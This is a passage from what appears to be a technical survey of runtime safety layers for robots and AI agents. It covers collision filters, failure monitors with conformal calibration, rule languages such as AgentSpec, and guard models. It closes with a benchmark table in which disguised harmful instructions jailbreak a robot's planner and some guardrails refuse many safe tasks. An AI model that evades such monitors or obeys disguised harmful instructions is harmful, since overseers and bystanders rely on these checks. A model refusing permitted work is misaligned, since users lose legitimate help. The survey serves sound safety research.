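The third robot, the two-armed Aloha, had to exchange pots in simulation. Without the filter, it succeeded in 44 percent of 16 episodes and was in collision 1.2 percent of the time. With the filter, it had no collisions but also no successes. It typically grasped the pot and then got stuck, although the filter intervened in only 20 percent of steps. Beaudin and colleagues think the corrections pushed the controller, a vision-language-action model, into situations unlike those in its training. The theory lets engineers design a filter without knowing the main controller, but a learned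 controller can still fail when the filter changes its movements.

Moving the filter between the three robots required a description file for each and a few new settings, such as the largest movement per step. The method assumes that a perception system supplies the position and size of every object, and that objects stay still or change only occasionally. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles, such as people, to future work. On the xArm7, checking each action took 0.2 seconds on average and 0.54 seconds at worst. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.8 m in 0.54 seconds.

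### CrossSafe

Tabbara and colleagues train a single value function and a single fallback for all arms. They reason that much of avoiding an obstacle, including detecting it and choosing which way to move, is the same for every arm, while the joint movements needed to do so differ.

Both rely on HoloBrain-0, a pretrained robot model that turns depth-camera images into descriptions of small patches of the scene. It also produces one description for each link of the robot. Tabbara and colleagues leave that model unchanged and add information relevant to collisions, such as each link's velocity and its position as a fraction of the arm's reach. Their network combines each link's description with those of the scene patches, using their distance and direction. It then gives each link a safety score for the proposed action. The robot's overall score is approximately the lowest of these, and if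 it is negative, the fallback moves the joints instead. The network uses the same weights for every link, so it accepts arms with six or seven joints.

The training target is a modified version of the recursion for V:

y = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of Q(x′, u) }

Q is the network's score for an action, x′ is the next state, and γ is a discount of 0.9, a different constant from the γ in the barrier function. At 25 steps per second, this discount gives a collision one second ahead only about 7 percent of the weight of an immediate one, so the score can stay positive until the robot is fairly close to colliding.

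Tabbara and colleagues used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting bread in a basket. They placed a drink carton in the arm's path, and a motion planner that ignored the carton served as the main controller. They trained five versions of the filter, each on four robots, and tested every version on all five. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, followed by the percentage in which the robot completed its task:

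| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and others | Filter trained only on other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 / 32.8 | 42.5 / 27.9 | 40.0 / 30.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 / 24.0 | 13.3 / 2.2 | 44.4 / 4.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 / 40.4 | 57.1 / 28.0 | 60.4 / 45.2 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 / 37.2 | 56.9 / 37.6 | 48.4 / 38.8 |
| Piper | 51.6 / 26.8 | 29.3 / 22.6 | 56.0 / 29.2 |
| Average | 64.1 / 32.2 | 39.8 / 23.7 | 49.8 / 29.4 |

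On average, the filter reduced collisions on robots it had not trained on, which is a meaningful result for a new kind of transfer. It also lowered the average contact force from 180 to 103 newtons. But the robots still hit the carton in half of the episodes, so the filter could not be relied on to protect people working beside the arm.

The largest improvement is misleading. On the Aloha, collisions fell to 13.3 percent when that robot was in the training set, but it completed almost none of its tasks, and an arm that makes little progress has few chances to hit anything. Without the Aloha, the average collision rate for robots in the training set falls only from 63.5 to 46.5 percent.

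With a filter trained on the other four robots, the Piper collided in 140 of 250 episodes, compared with 129 without the filter, and only one of the five tasks improved. Someone installing the filter on a new robot could not know in advance whether it would behave like the ARX-X5 or the Piper. They would have to test it first, which reduces the advantage of not having to train it on that robot.

The Franka is the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm, while the other four robots have six. The network had to produce a movement for a joint that none of its training robots had. The filter reduced the Franka's collision rate from 66.0 to 60.4 percent, or 14 fewer episodes in 250, and the robot completed more tasks. When Tabbara and colleagues removed the added link information, the weighting by distance and direction, or both, the Franka collided more often than with no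 filter. Across all five held-out robots, however, the version with both removed had a collision rate of 51.5 percent, only slightly above the full version's 49.8 percent, and completed more tasks.

Tabbara and colleagues also trained filters on one robot each, to see whether training on several helps. On robots outside their training, these single-robot filters had a collision rate of 54.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the five models. The filters trained on four robots had a rate of 49.8 percent, with a deviation of 8.3 points. With five models of each kind, the 4.6-point difference could easily be chance. On their own robots, the single-robot filters had a slightly lower average collision rate, 37.6 percent compared with 39.8, but their results varied far more, with a deviation of 21.3 points compared with 3.8. Training on several robots may therefore make a filter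 more consistent on familiar robots, but the evidence that it helps with unfamiliar ones is weak. The four-robot filters also started with four times as many recorded movements, so any benefit may not come from variety alone.

Even the held-out robots may not have been completely new. Tabbara and colleagues excluded them from the filter's training, but note that HoloBrain-0 may have seen them during its own training. The carton was also the same in training and testing.

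Speed is another obstacle to using the filter on a physical robot, which nobody has yet tried. One pass through the network takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor Tabbara and colleagues used, but the robot needs a new command every 40. This delay doesn't matter in simulation, which can pause until the network finishes. The encoder, HoloBrain-0, takes 60 of the 73 milliseconds, so a smaller filter would not help unless it also used a faster encoder. The filter also has no formal guarantee, though Tabbara and colleagues suggest calibrating its scores with conformal prediction to get a statistical one.

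### EmbodiSteer

The widest test across arms is in *EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion policy learned hand movements from demonstrations with a gripper that was not attached to any arm. A motion planner generated the demonstrations for the simulated tests, and people recorded them with a handheld gripper for the physical tests. The policy starts with random movements and removes the noise in steps. EmbodiSteer converts each step into joint movements for the arm in use, then nudges the joints away from nearby obstacles while changing the hand's path as little as possible.

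Wang and colleagues tested this on nine simulated arms and three tasks, with obstacles absent from the policy's training. Collisions fell from 57.6 to 11.5 percent of episodes, and task success rose from 35.7 to 64.2 percent. On two physical arms, a UR5 and a Franka Panda, the unassisted policy collided in 58 of 60 trials. EmbodiSteer reduced that to four and raised successes from 25 to 47. These results are much stronger evidence of transfer than five runs on one arm. The system ran at almost ten updates a second.

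However, EmbodiSteer changes the policy's calculations from inside, so it is not a separate safety layer and works only with diffusion policies. Wang and colleagues also tested a method closer to a safety layer, which left the policy unchanged and used a barrier function to correct its finished plan once. This method provided most of the benefit without access to the policy, reducing collisions to 17.9 percent and raising success to 57.0 percent.

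Results again differed widely between arms, which the averages don't show. When turning on a tap, the collision rate fell from 40 to 2 percent on the seven-joint Kinova Gen3 but stayed at 88 percent on the Rizon 4. EmbodiSteer makes small local corrections and cannot plan a different route, so some arms may have been unable to avoid the obstacles. EmbodiSteer has no formal guarantee and, like Any-Body Guard, must be given the position and shape of each obstacle.

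### Other controllers, surroundings and rules

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) keeps the robot the same and varies its software and surroundings. It tests the filter on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with combinations of three route planners and three walking controllers. The tests, both simulated and physical, include obstacles and types of ground that were new to the filter.

Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, applied one collision guard to five learned navigation agents, which follow spoken or written directions through a simulated building. Many simulators let an agent slide along a wall it has hit, so collisions hardly affect its score. When Pham switched sliding off, the guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62 to 98 percent, depending on the agent, and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points. Depth measurements and the agent's recent movements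 predicted collisions better than signals from inside the agent did. This helps explain why one guard worked for all five agents, since measurements of the surroundings do not depend on which agent is in control.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), by the same team as CrossSafe, varies the safety rule instead. The study compares one learned filter, which is told in words what rule to follow, such as which object to avoid, with separate filters trained for each rule.

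### What a new arm has to supply

Any-Body Guard and CrossSafe both need the new robot's description file, so training a network on many robots has not removed the need for a model of the new one. The file gives Any-Body Guard the shape of the arm for its collision checks, and gives CrossSafe the position and motion of each link. Manufacturers usually provide it, so neither method takes much work to set up on a new arm.

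They differ more in how they represent the surroundings. Any-Body Guard needs a list of objects with their positions and sizes, so it can't account for a cup that the perception system misses. If the owner wants the arm to avoid something new, they only need to add it to the list. CrossSafe works directly from calibrated depth cameras and needs no such list when in use. But its training determined what counts as a failure, and it has trained with only one drink carton. Engineers would probably have to retrain it for a very different obstacle, or for a rule about something other than collisions.

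Neither filter takes the new arm's weight or braking strength as input. Any-Body Guard assumes that the arm will reach the posture it commands, and CrossSafe receives speeds and speed limits but no braking figures. A hand moving at 1 m/s needs 10 cm to stop if the arm can slow it at 5 m/s², and 20 cm if a heavy load halves that deceleration. The description file's geometry is the same in both cases, so engineers would still have to measure the new arm's stopping distance and add a margin for it.

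## Learned failure detectors for robot policies

A collision can be defined geometrically, but a robot arm can also fail by missing its grasp, dropping a pot or freezing halfway through a task. Researchers train monitors to detect such failures using recordings of robots that succeeded or failed. Some monitors use camera images, while others use the internal activations of the robot's policy, which are the numbers its neural network computes to turn an image into a movement.

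*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents an activation monitor for vision-language-action models. These models succeed in up to 80 or 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks, but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. Most earlier detectors needed separate training for each task, which does not suit a robot that keeps receiving new instructions. Gu and colleagues wanted one detector that would also work on tasks it was not trained on.

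### How SAFE works

At each step, SAFE takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into a movement. A small network converts them into a number between 0 and 1, and SAFE adds up these numbers over the run:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here e is the list of activations at one step, g is the small network, and σ maps g's output to the range from 0 to 1. A run with many suspicious steps builds up a high score. A second version of SAFE replaces the sum with a network that has a memory of earlier steps. Both versions add less than a millisecond per step.

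The training data are recorded runs, each with a single label for success or failure. For the physical test, Gu and colleagues recorded a Franka arm on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They excluded three of the tasks from training.

The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. In simulation, the summing version of SAFE reached 81 percent on familiar tasks and 78 percent on new ones. On the Franka, it reached 87 percent on familiar tasks but 64 percent on new ones. A simpler method, which compares the activations with stored examples from successful and failed runs, got 80 and 60 percent.

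The drop on the Franka matters for reuse. For two of the policies in simulation, activations from failing runs clustered in the same region regardless of the task, which is why a detector could transfer between tasks. Gu and colleagues did not find failing runs so clearly separated on the Franka. They suggest that its tasks were more varied, so runs failed in more varied ways. A household robot would face even more varied tasks.

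These tests changed the task but kept the robot and policy. One simulated benchmark had two robots, each with a separately trained copy of the policy. The copies represented the world differently in their activations, so Gu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each robot.

### How early the warning comes

A person watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have intervened. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With one policy in simulation, it flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector has probably learned to recognise starting scenes from which the policy tends to fail.

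The marked failure times are imprecise. An arm that keeps missing its grasp has no single moment of failure, and the annotators marked the failure only after a few misses. A warning that comes before the marked time can therefore still come after the first miss.

Run length can also make a detector look better than it is. A simulator usually ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, found that on one set of simulated tasks, a detector that used only elapsed time would catch every failure with about 10 percent false alarms. They avoid this problem, as do Gu and colleagues, by scoring each run only up to the length of the shortest run for that task, so that elapsed time alone does no better than chance.

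### Conformal calibration

The monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Researchers usually set it by conformal calibration, which limits how often successful runs trigger false alarms. Suppose engineers want a rate of at most 5 percent:

1. They record 99 successful runs that they did not use for training.
2. They note the highest score in each run.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.

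With n runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

This works because, if a new successful run resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. This holds however the network computes the score.

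The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have recorded. For any one set, the true rate will usually lie between 2 and 10 percent. The method needs at least 19 runs for a 5 percent target and 99 for a 1 percent target.

Conformal calibration of this kind limits false alarms but does not guarantee any detection rate for failures. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the same 5 percent limit and catch 5 percent of the failures.

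### Why a new robot or site breaks the guarantee

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and a third of the calibration runs had scores that peaked above 0.4. The robot then moves to a site with dimmer light, which changes the camera images and so the activations, and raises the peak score of every successful run by 0.2. A third of the successful runs will now trigger a false alarm.

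Even a new task can be enough. Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, and false alarms exceeded the target in three of five benchmarks. (SAFE uses a threshold that changes over the course of a run, but its guarantee depends on the same condition.)

Engineers can recalibrate the detector with new successful runs recorded at the new site. This restores the false-alarm rate, but only by moving the threshold. If failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones, no threshold will separate them. Jadhav and colleagues found this problem in 434 recorded runs of four policies on a small physical arm, the SO-101. They trained a monitor on one task and tested it on another, which had its own version of the policy. The monitor's ROC-AUC, measured within each task, fell from 62 to 54 percent, close to guessing. It was weak even on the first task, probably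 because it had only ten runs to learn from.

To remedy this, their method refits the last layer of the monitor's network after each run, using the outcomes so far. This raised the figure after the switch to 66 percent. In the first ten runs after a switch, the learning monitor was no better than the unchanged one, but by runs 21 to 30 it reached 71 percent, compared with 51 percent for the unchanged monitor. The robot has to fail a number of times before the monitor improves, which is acceptable if a failure means a dropped cube but not if it means an injury. Before any switch, the learning monitor was worse than the unchanged one.

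The threshold also keeps changing, but only after successful runs. With a target of 10 percent, a false alarm raises it by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore offsets nine successful runs without an alarm, which keeps the long-run false-alarm rate near 10 percent. In simulation, the overall rate stayed between 8 and 9 percent, but it rose to 19 to 37 percent when the lighting and the objects changed together.

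*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains and calibrates a SAFE-style detector on runs with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. This improved detection with every policy tested, in simulation and on a physical Franka, but it prepares the detector only for the kinds of change that engineers think of beforehand.

One of their comparisons shows that these detectors still need much improvement. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With one policy on the physical robot, SAFE scored 0.41 on average over a range of thresholds, and the improved version scored 0.54. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

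### Newer detectors on other tasks and policies

SAFE labels every step of a run as a success or failure according to how the run ended. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only the step with the highest failure score in a failed run with the highest-scoring step in a successful one. It also trains the score to stay higher after its sharpest rise than before it. The detector thus learns roughly when a failure begins without anyone marking the time.

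They tested this with three policies in simulation and one on a physical xArm 6. Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm:

| Physical test | SAFE | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cube tasks, familiar | 99% | 97% |
| Cube tasks, new | 80% | 91% |
| Kitchen tasks, familiar | 78% | 97% |
| Kitchen tasks, new | 88% | 97% |

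The new method transfers better to new tasks on the same robot. In simulation, Park and colleagues also asked a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whether the robot in the video had failed. It was right 71 percent of the time by the same measure, compared with 84 percent for their detector. It also took 2.3 seconds per step, while the detector took a thousandth of a second.

Other detectors don't need recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only successful runs and a description of the task. It checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is making progress. The second check catches robots that have stalled even though their plans remain consistent.

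*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also compares successive plans, and it measures how far the policy's activations are from those in its training data. The tests covered two policies on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs of each. On a task with cups, the detector scored 0.93 with one policy and 0.63 with the other. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a detector that works well with one policy will do so with another, even on the same task. Part of the gap may come from the score itself, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct. That share is higher for a policy that fails more often, even if the detector is equally good.

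### The base-rate problem

Suppose a robot fails in one run out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 95 percent of failures but raises false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 successful runs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 percent, signal real failures.

If the robot failed in 40 percent of its runs, 93 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Robots fail about this often in research tests. Half of the Franka runs in the SAFE tests were failures, and the robot in Park and colleagues' physical tests failed in more than a third of its runs. Their accuracy figures also come from false-alarm targets of 15 to 25 percent. As policies improve, a smaller share of the same monitor's alarms will be correct.

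If one run in 1,000 fails, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration would then need more than 1,000 successful runs, which engineers would have to record again for each new site. The alarm threshold would also be much higher, and the monitor would still have to catch nearly as many failures as it did at the lower one. The same calculation applies to guard models that screen the actions of software agents.

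An operator who gets about 50 false alarms for each real one has much more reason to switch off the monitor than an F-16 pilot has to switch off Auto GCAS.

### Rules that can change without retraining

SAFE learns what counts as a failure from the labels in its training data. If the owner adds a rule that the robot must keep a metre away from people, someone has to label runs and retrain the detector. Two designs from May 2026 avoid this by combining a learned network with formal rules.

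In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate safety-relevant quantities, such as the clearance in each direction, from images. People then write rules about these quantities in temporal logic. A rule can require a condition to hold in all of the last few steps or in at least one of them.

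Each rule has a value that measures by how much it holds. Suppose a robot must keep at least 1 metre from pedestrians, and the network estimates its distance over three steps as 4, 3 and 5 metres. The margins are 3, 2 and 4 metres, and the value of "always at least 1 metre" is the smallest, 2 metres. If two rules must both hold, their combined value is the smaller one, and if either is enough, it is the larger one. Taking the smallest or largest of several numbers never magnifies an error. If the network overestimates each margin by at most 0.5 metres, the true value is therefore at least 1.5 metres. The same allowance works for every rule built in this way, so engineers only have to calibrate the network's errors once.

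Hoxha and colleagues compared two versions. The first estimates seven quantities at each step and stores the estimates. The second directly estimates 70 values, the smallest and largest value of each quantity over five time windows. They prove that these 70 values are the least information that supports every rule built from them. The first version makes easier estimates, but it has to allow for the worst error at any step in the window, so it becomes more cautious as the window grows.

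The first test was a simulated robot crossing a junction with three pedestrians, seen from above. The network was trained on 5,000 runs and calibrated on another 1,000. The robot kept enough clearance in front at almost every step. Both versions confirmed this about 99 percent of the time for the shortest window. For a window of 16 steps, the direct version confirmed it 87 percent of the time and the stored version 60 percent.

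The second test used recorded traffic from Waymo. The images were simple overhead drawings of the recorded vehicle positions, so the test did not require finding vehicles in camera images. Both versions met their target, a bound that holds with at least 90 percent probability at a randomly chosen moment.

Such a target can hide serious errors. One safety rule in the Waymo test held 96 percent of the time. The direct version confirmed it at 85 percent of moments, and 98.5 percent of those confirmations were right. But when the car was breaking the rule, the monitor wrongly confirmed safety 32 percent of the time. Safe moments are so common that these errors hardly affect the overall figure. A stricter calibration, which covers every moment of a run at once, produced no wrong confirmations in the tests, but it confirmed the rule only 52 percent of the time.

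Engineers can reuse this monitor for any rule that combines the quantities and time windows it already estimates. A rule about whether a pedestrian is a child would require a new output and new training data. Using the monitor in a new city would require new calibration runs with known distances, since the guarantee again depends on exchangeability. The rules refer only to the past, so engineers would have to build the stopping distance into a rule to get a warning in time.

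### Rules written with pictures

Some conditions, such as whether a gripper is holding an object, are hard to express as distances or speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define them with reference pictures. A pretrained network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. A condition counts as true when the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference picture. Temporal logic combines the conditions into rules, such as "grasp the object and later put it in the box".

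In one example, the reference pictures show an empty gripper and the rule is that the gripper must always stay empty. In four successive frames, the distance to the nearest reference picture is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the fourth frame, in which the robot has grasped the object, breaks the rule.

Conformal calibration can again set the threshold, but here it limits missed events instead of false alarms. For each calibration run, engineers record the largest distance between the reference picture and any frame that shows the condition. With 40 runs and a 10 percent target, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. If the calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable, the monitor should recognise every frame in which the condition holds in at least 90 percent of new runs.

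Kapoor and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car that had to reach one corner of a map and avoid another. With a threshold chosen for the best F1, the monitor detected 83 percent of the frames in which the car was at its goal (recall), and 87 percent of its detections were correct (precision). The conformal threshold raised recall to 93 percent but lowered precision to 79 percent. The conformal monitor still missed 8 percent of the frames in which the car was in the corner it had to avoid.

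On three simulated tasks with robot arms, the monitor's average F1 was 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 and 0.75 of two other monitors that use embeddings. Its F1 ranged from 0.96 for picking up and placing an object to 0.59 for sorting blocks. On five recordings of physical robots, the monitor averaged 0.81 and got the order of events right in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, scored 0.39. Five recordings are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

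This is the easiest of these monitors to adapt to a new rule, because adding a condition takes only a new picture and a new threshold. But the condition must be visible to the pretrained network, and a hot pan may look exactly like a cold one. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor got the order wrong in the recording where the stages of the task looked most alike to the network.

### From an alarm to a safe response

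Gu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop, backtrack or ask for help after an alarm, but they did not interrupt any runs when testing. Jadhav and colleagues also worked with recordings on the physical arm. In simulation, their monitor raised an alarm in 48 percent of failing runs on one benchmark sooner than the task's shortest successful run took to finish, compared with 39 percent for the unchanged monitor. They point out that an alarm this early may still come after the failure has become unrecoverable.

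A failure detector such as SAFE estimates whether the policy will fail if it carries on. The monitor in the safety filter theorem must instead determine whether the fallback would still work after the next action. For example, a robot that has frozen in front of an open drawer will fail its task but is in no danger, while one whose grip on a glass is slipping may have no safe action left.

The labels also differ from a safety specification. A run that times out counts as a failure even if the robot harms nobody, while a run in which the robot hits someone's arm but still delivers the cup counts as a success. SAFE would learn to flag the first run but not the second.

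In Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, the monitor produces a new score every half second, each time the policy plans its next movements. A glass that slips from a gripper 80 cm above the floor lands in 0.4 seconds, so an alarm can help with such accidents only if it comes before the glass starts to slip.

If a person stops a run after an alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so a monitor that learns from outcomes loses the most useful training cases.

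The hardest part to reuse may be the fallback. CrossSafe trains one together with its monitor, but only for avoiding collisions. A detector that covers many tasks needs a safe response for each. Stopping is fine for an arm above an empty table. An arm holding a pan of oil over a lit hob has to put the pan down somewhere else first, but the policy that would normally do this is the one the monitor has just flagged.

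## Rules and guard models for software agents, household robots and cars

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending payments. Falling back to a safe state is often easier for a software agent than for a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil, because a safety layer can refuse to run a command and leave everything as it was. Specifying what to prevent is harder. A distance formula covers much of what a car must avoid, but no single formula covers deleting the wrong file, paying the wrong person and pouring water on a laptop. Developers either write rules for such cases or have a second language model, called a guard model, check the agent's actions.

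### One rule language for three kinds of agent

AgentSpec is a small programming language for safety rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (*AGENTSPEC*, 2025) used it on an agent that writes and runs code, a simulated household robot and Baidu's driving system, Apollo.

Each rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check is a set of conditions, and the enforcement is what the layer does if all the conditions hold. One of the rules for the household robot prevents damage from pouring:

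- Trigger: the robot is about to pour something.
- Check: the target is not on the list of wettable objects.
- Enforcement: stop.

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The rule does not apply to the first four steps, so the robot carries them out. Before the last step, the layer finds that the laptop is not on the list and ends the task. Houseplants are on the list, so the robot may water them.

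Because the list contains what the robot may wet, the layer protects any object that nobody thought of, but the robot will not water an unlisted plant until someone adds it. The rule also does not depend on what is in the mug, so the robot could pour bleach on the houseplant.

Besides stopping the agent, a rule can make it ask the user, carry out a predefined action or reconsider its plan. For example, a rule might let an agent pay family members directly but require the user's confirmation before it pays anyone else. Asking the agent to reconsider is the weakest option, since it returns the decision to the language model that the safety layer is meant to check.

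The three systems shared the language and the engine that applies the rules. Developers had to supply the events, conditions and many of the responses for each domain:

| | Code agent | Household robot | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of an event | about to run Python code | about to pour or throw something | detects a red light |
| Example of a condition | the command is destructive | the object is fragile | an obstacle is within a set distance |
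| Example of a response | ask the user | stop | keep a longer following distance |

The engine also needs a connection to each system. Wang, Poskitt and Sun connected the engine to LangChain, a common framework for software agents, where it can step in before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. Apollo works differently, so AgentSpec instead turns the rules into instructions for Apollo's motion planner.

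Each condition is a short program that needs input, such as which object is the laptop. A simulator supplies this directly, but a physical robot would need a perception system to recognise the laptop. The pouring rule would fail if that system misidentified the laptop as a tray of seedlings.

### Results with hand-written rules

The household test used SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and hazardous instructions for a simulated robot. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out 29 percent of the instructions that posed a fire hazard and 79 percent of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With AgentSpec, it carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the ten categories. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 percent.

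The driving test used eight scenarios in which a self-driving car broke a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. With AgentSpec, the car complied in every run. The rules came from an earlier project, FixDrive, so this test mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and apply existing driving rules.

When the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, one of these rules sets the following distance to 10 metres and the distance for giving way to 15 metres, whatever the speed. In RSS, the safe distance grows with speed. A car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less. The rule also leaves the braking to Apollo's planner, so it adjusts the main controller instead of overriding it.

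The code test covered 25 kinds of risk, with 30 instructions for each. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 percent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun report a rate above 90 percent, which matches their figures if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for.

The researchers read the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. They did not test the rules on ordinary programming tasks, where false alarms would matter most.

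A few rules covered many cases:

| | Rules | Risky scenarios | Scenarios per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 25 | 750 | 30 |
| Household robot | 12 | 250 | 21 |
| Driving system | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |

The pouring rule alone prevents 96 of the 250 household hazards. However, Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the household and code rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. The code benchmark has 30 versions of each risk, so a rule written for one risk covers about 30 scenarios. The number of scenarios per rule depends as much on how repetitive the benchmark is as on how general the rules are. The perfect household score shows that the engine reliably applies its rules, but it is weak evidence about hazards that nobody described in advance.

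### Rules written by a language model

Developers must write new rules for each domain, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the code agent and the robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky scenarios and tested the rules on the rest. The model received no example scenarios for driving.

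The model's rules caught 87.26 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The household result is harder to interpret. The paper reports a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, but it also describes 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is what recall normally means.

The rules therefore missed either about 4 percent or about 29 percent of the hazards. The lower figure seems more likely, because there were 225 test cases and 215 of 225 is 95.56 percent. If so, it is unclear what the 70.96 percent measures.

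Many of the model's rules were too narrow. A rule protecting configuration files covered only the files and folders named in the examples. Another limited the car's speed in fog and rain, but only in the fast lane. A rule about what the robot may heat on a stove did not cover a kettle full of wine.

Other rules were too broad. One of the model's rules banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering plants. Another required the car to stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, giving way and overtaking.

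A person can find and correct such mistakes by reading the rules, which is much easier than finding a mistake in a neural network. A language model can therefore save a lot of work in a new domain, as long as someone who knows the domain reviews the rules it writes.

### Guard models

A guard model uses what it has learned about the world to assess each action, so developers may not need to write a rule for every hazard. An early example is GuardAgent (2024), a language model that reads a safety request and writes code to check another agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun object that developers have to set up GuardAgent by hand for each agent. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) object that it handles only text and relies on the model's internal knowledge instead of a written policy.

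ShieldAgent starts from written policies, such as the European Union's AI Act or a company handbook. A language model extracts rules from them, translates the rules into temporal logic and sorts them by the kind of action they cover. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses software tools to check which of their conditions are true.

The rules are not absolute. Each has a weight that ShieldAgent learns from real or simulated examples. The more weight the rules that hold would have if the agent acted, the higher the probability P(act). The layer allows the action if

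P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the only relevant rule forbids deleting data without consent, and its weight is 2. If the agent deletes data without consent, it breaks the rule, and if it holds back, it keeps it. The two probabilities are then in the ratio 1 to e², or about 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference is −0.76. With ε at −0.1, the layer blocks the deletion. If the learned weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the layer would allow it.

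Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some are inaccurate, and strictly enforcing them all would cause many false alarms. But an accurate rule can also get a low weight, and the agent can then break it.

On a benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent found 90.1 percent of the rule violations, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent. It also cut computing time by 58.2 percent. To use it on a new website, developers would have to supply the site's policies and fit new weights, but the procedure would stay the same.

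*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests a wider range of agents, with 580 scenarios in six domains. Three guardrails built for one agent framework recovered 19.9 percent of the failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. In some of the failures, the agent did not use a required tool. A monitor that can only block actions cannot correct such an omission, as Schneider's proof implies.

### Rules and guard models on the same robot

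Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared AgentSpec with five other safeguards on one simulated household robot. They took 300 harmful and 300 safe instructions from SafeAgentBench and disguised the harmful ones in several ways, as a malicious user might. The results below are for a robot that used the language model GPT-4o to plan its actions:

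| Safeguard | What it checks | Harmful instructions that caused the hazard | Safe instructions refused | Checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 47.7% | none | none |
| AgentSpec | each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | the instruction | 20.1% | 2.7% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | under 1 s |
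| RoboSafe | each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

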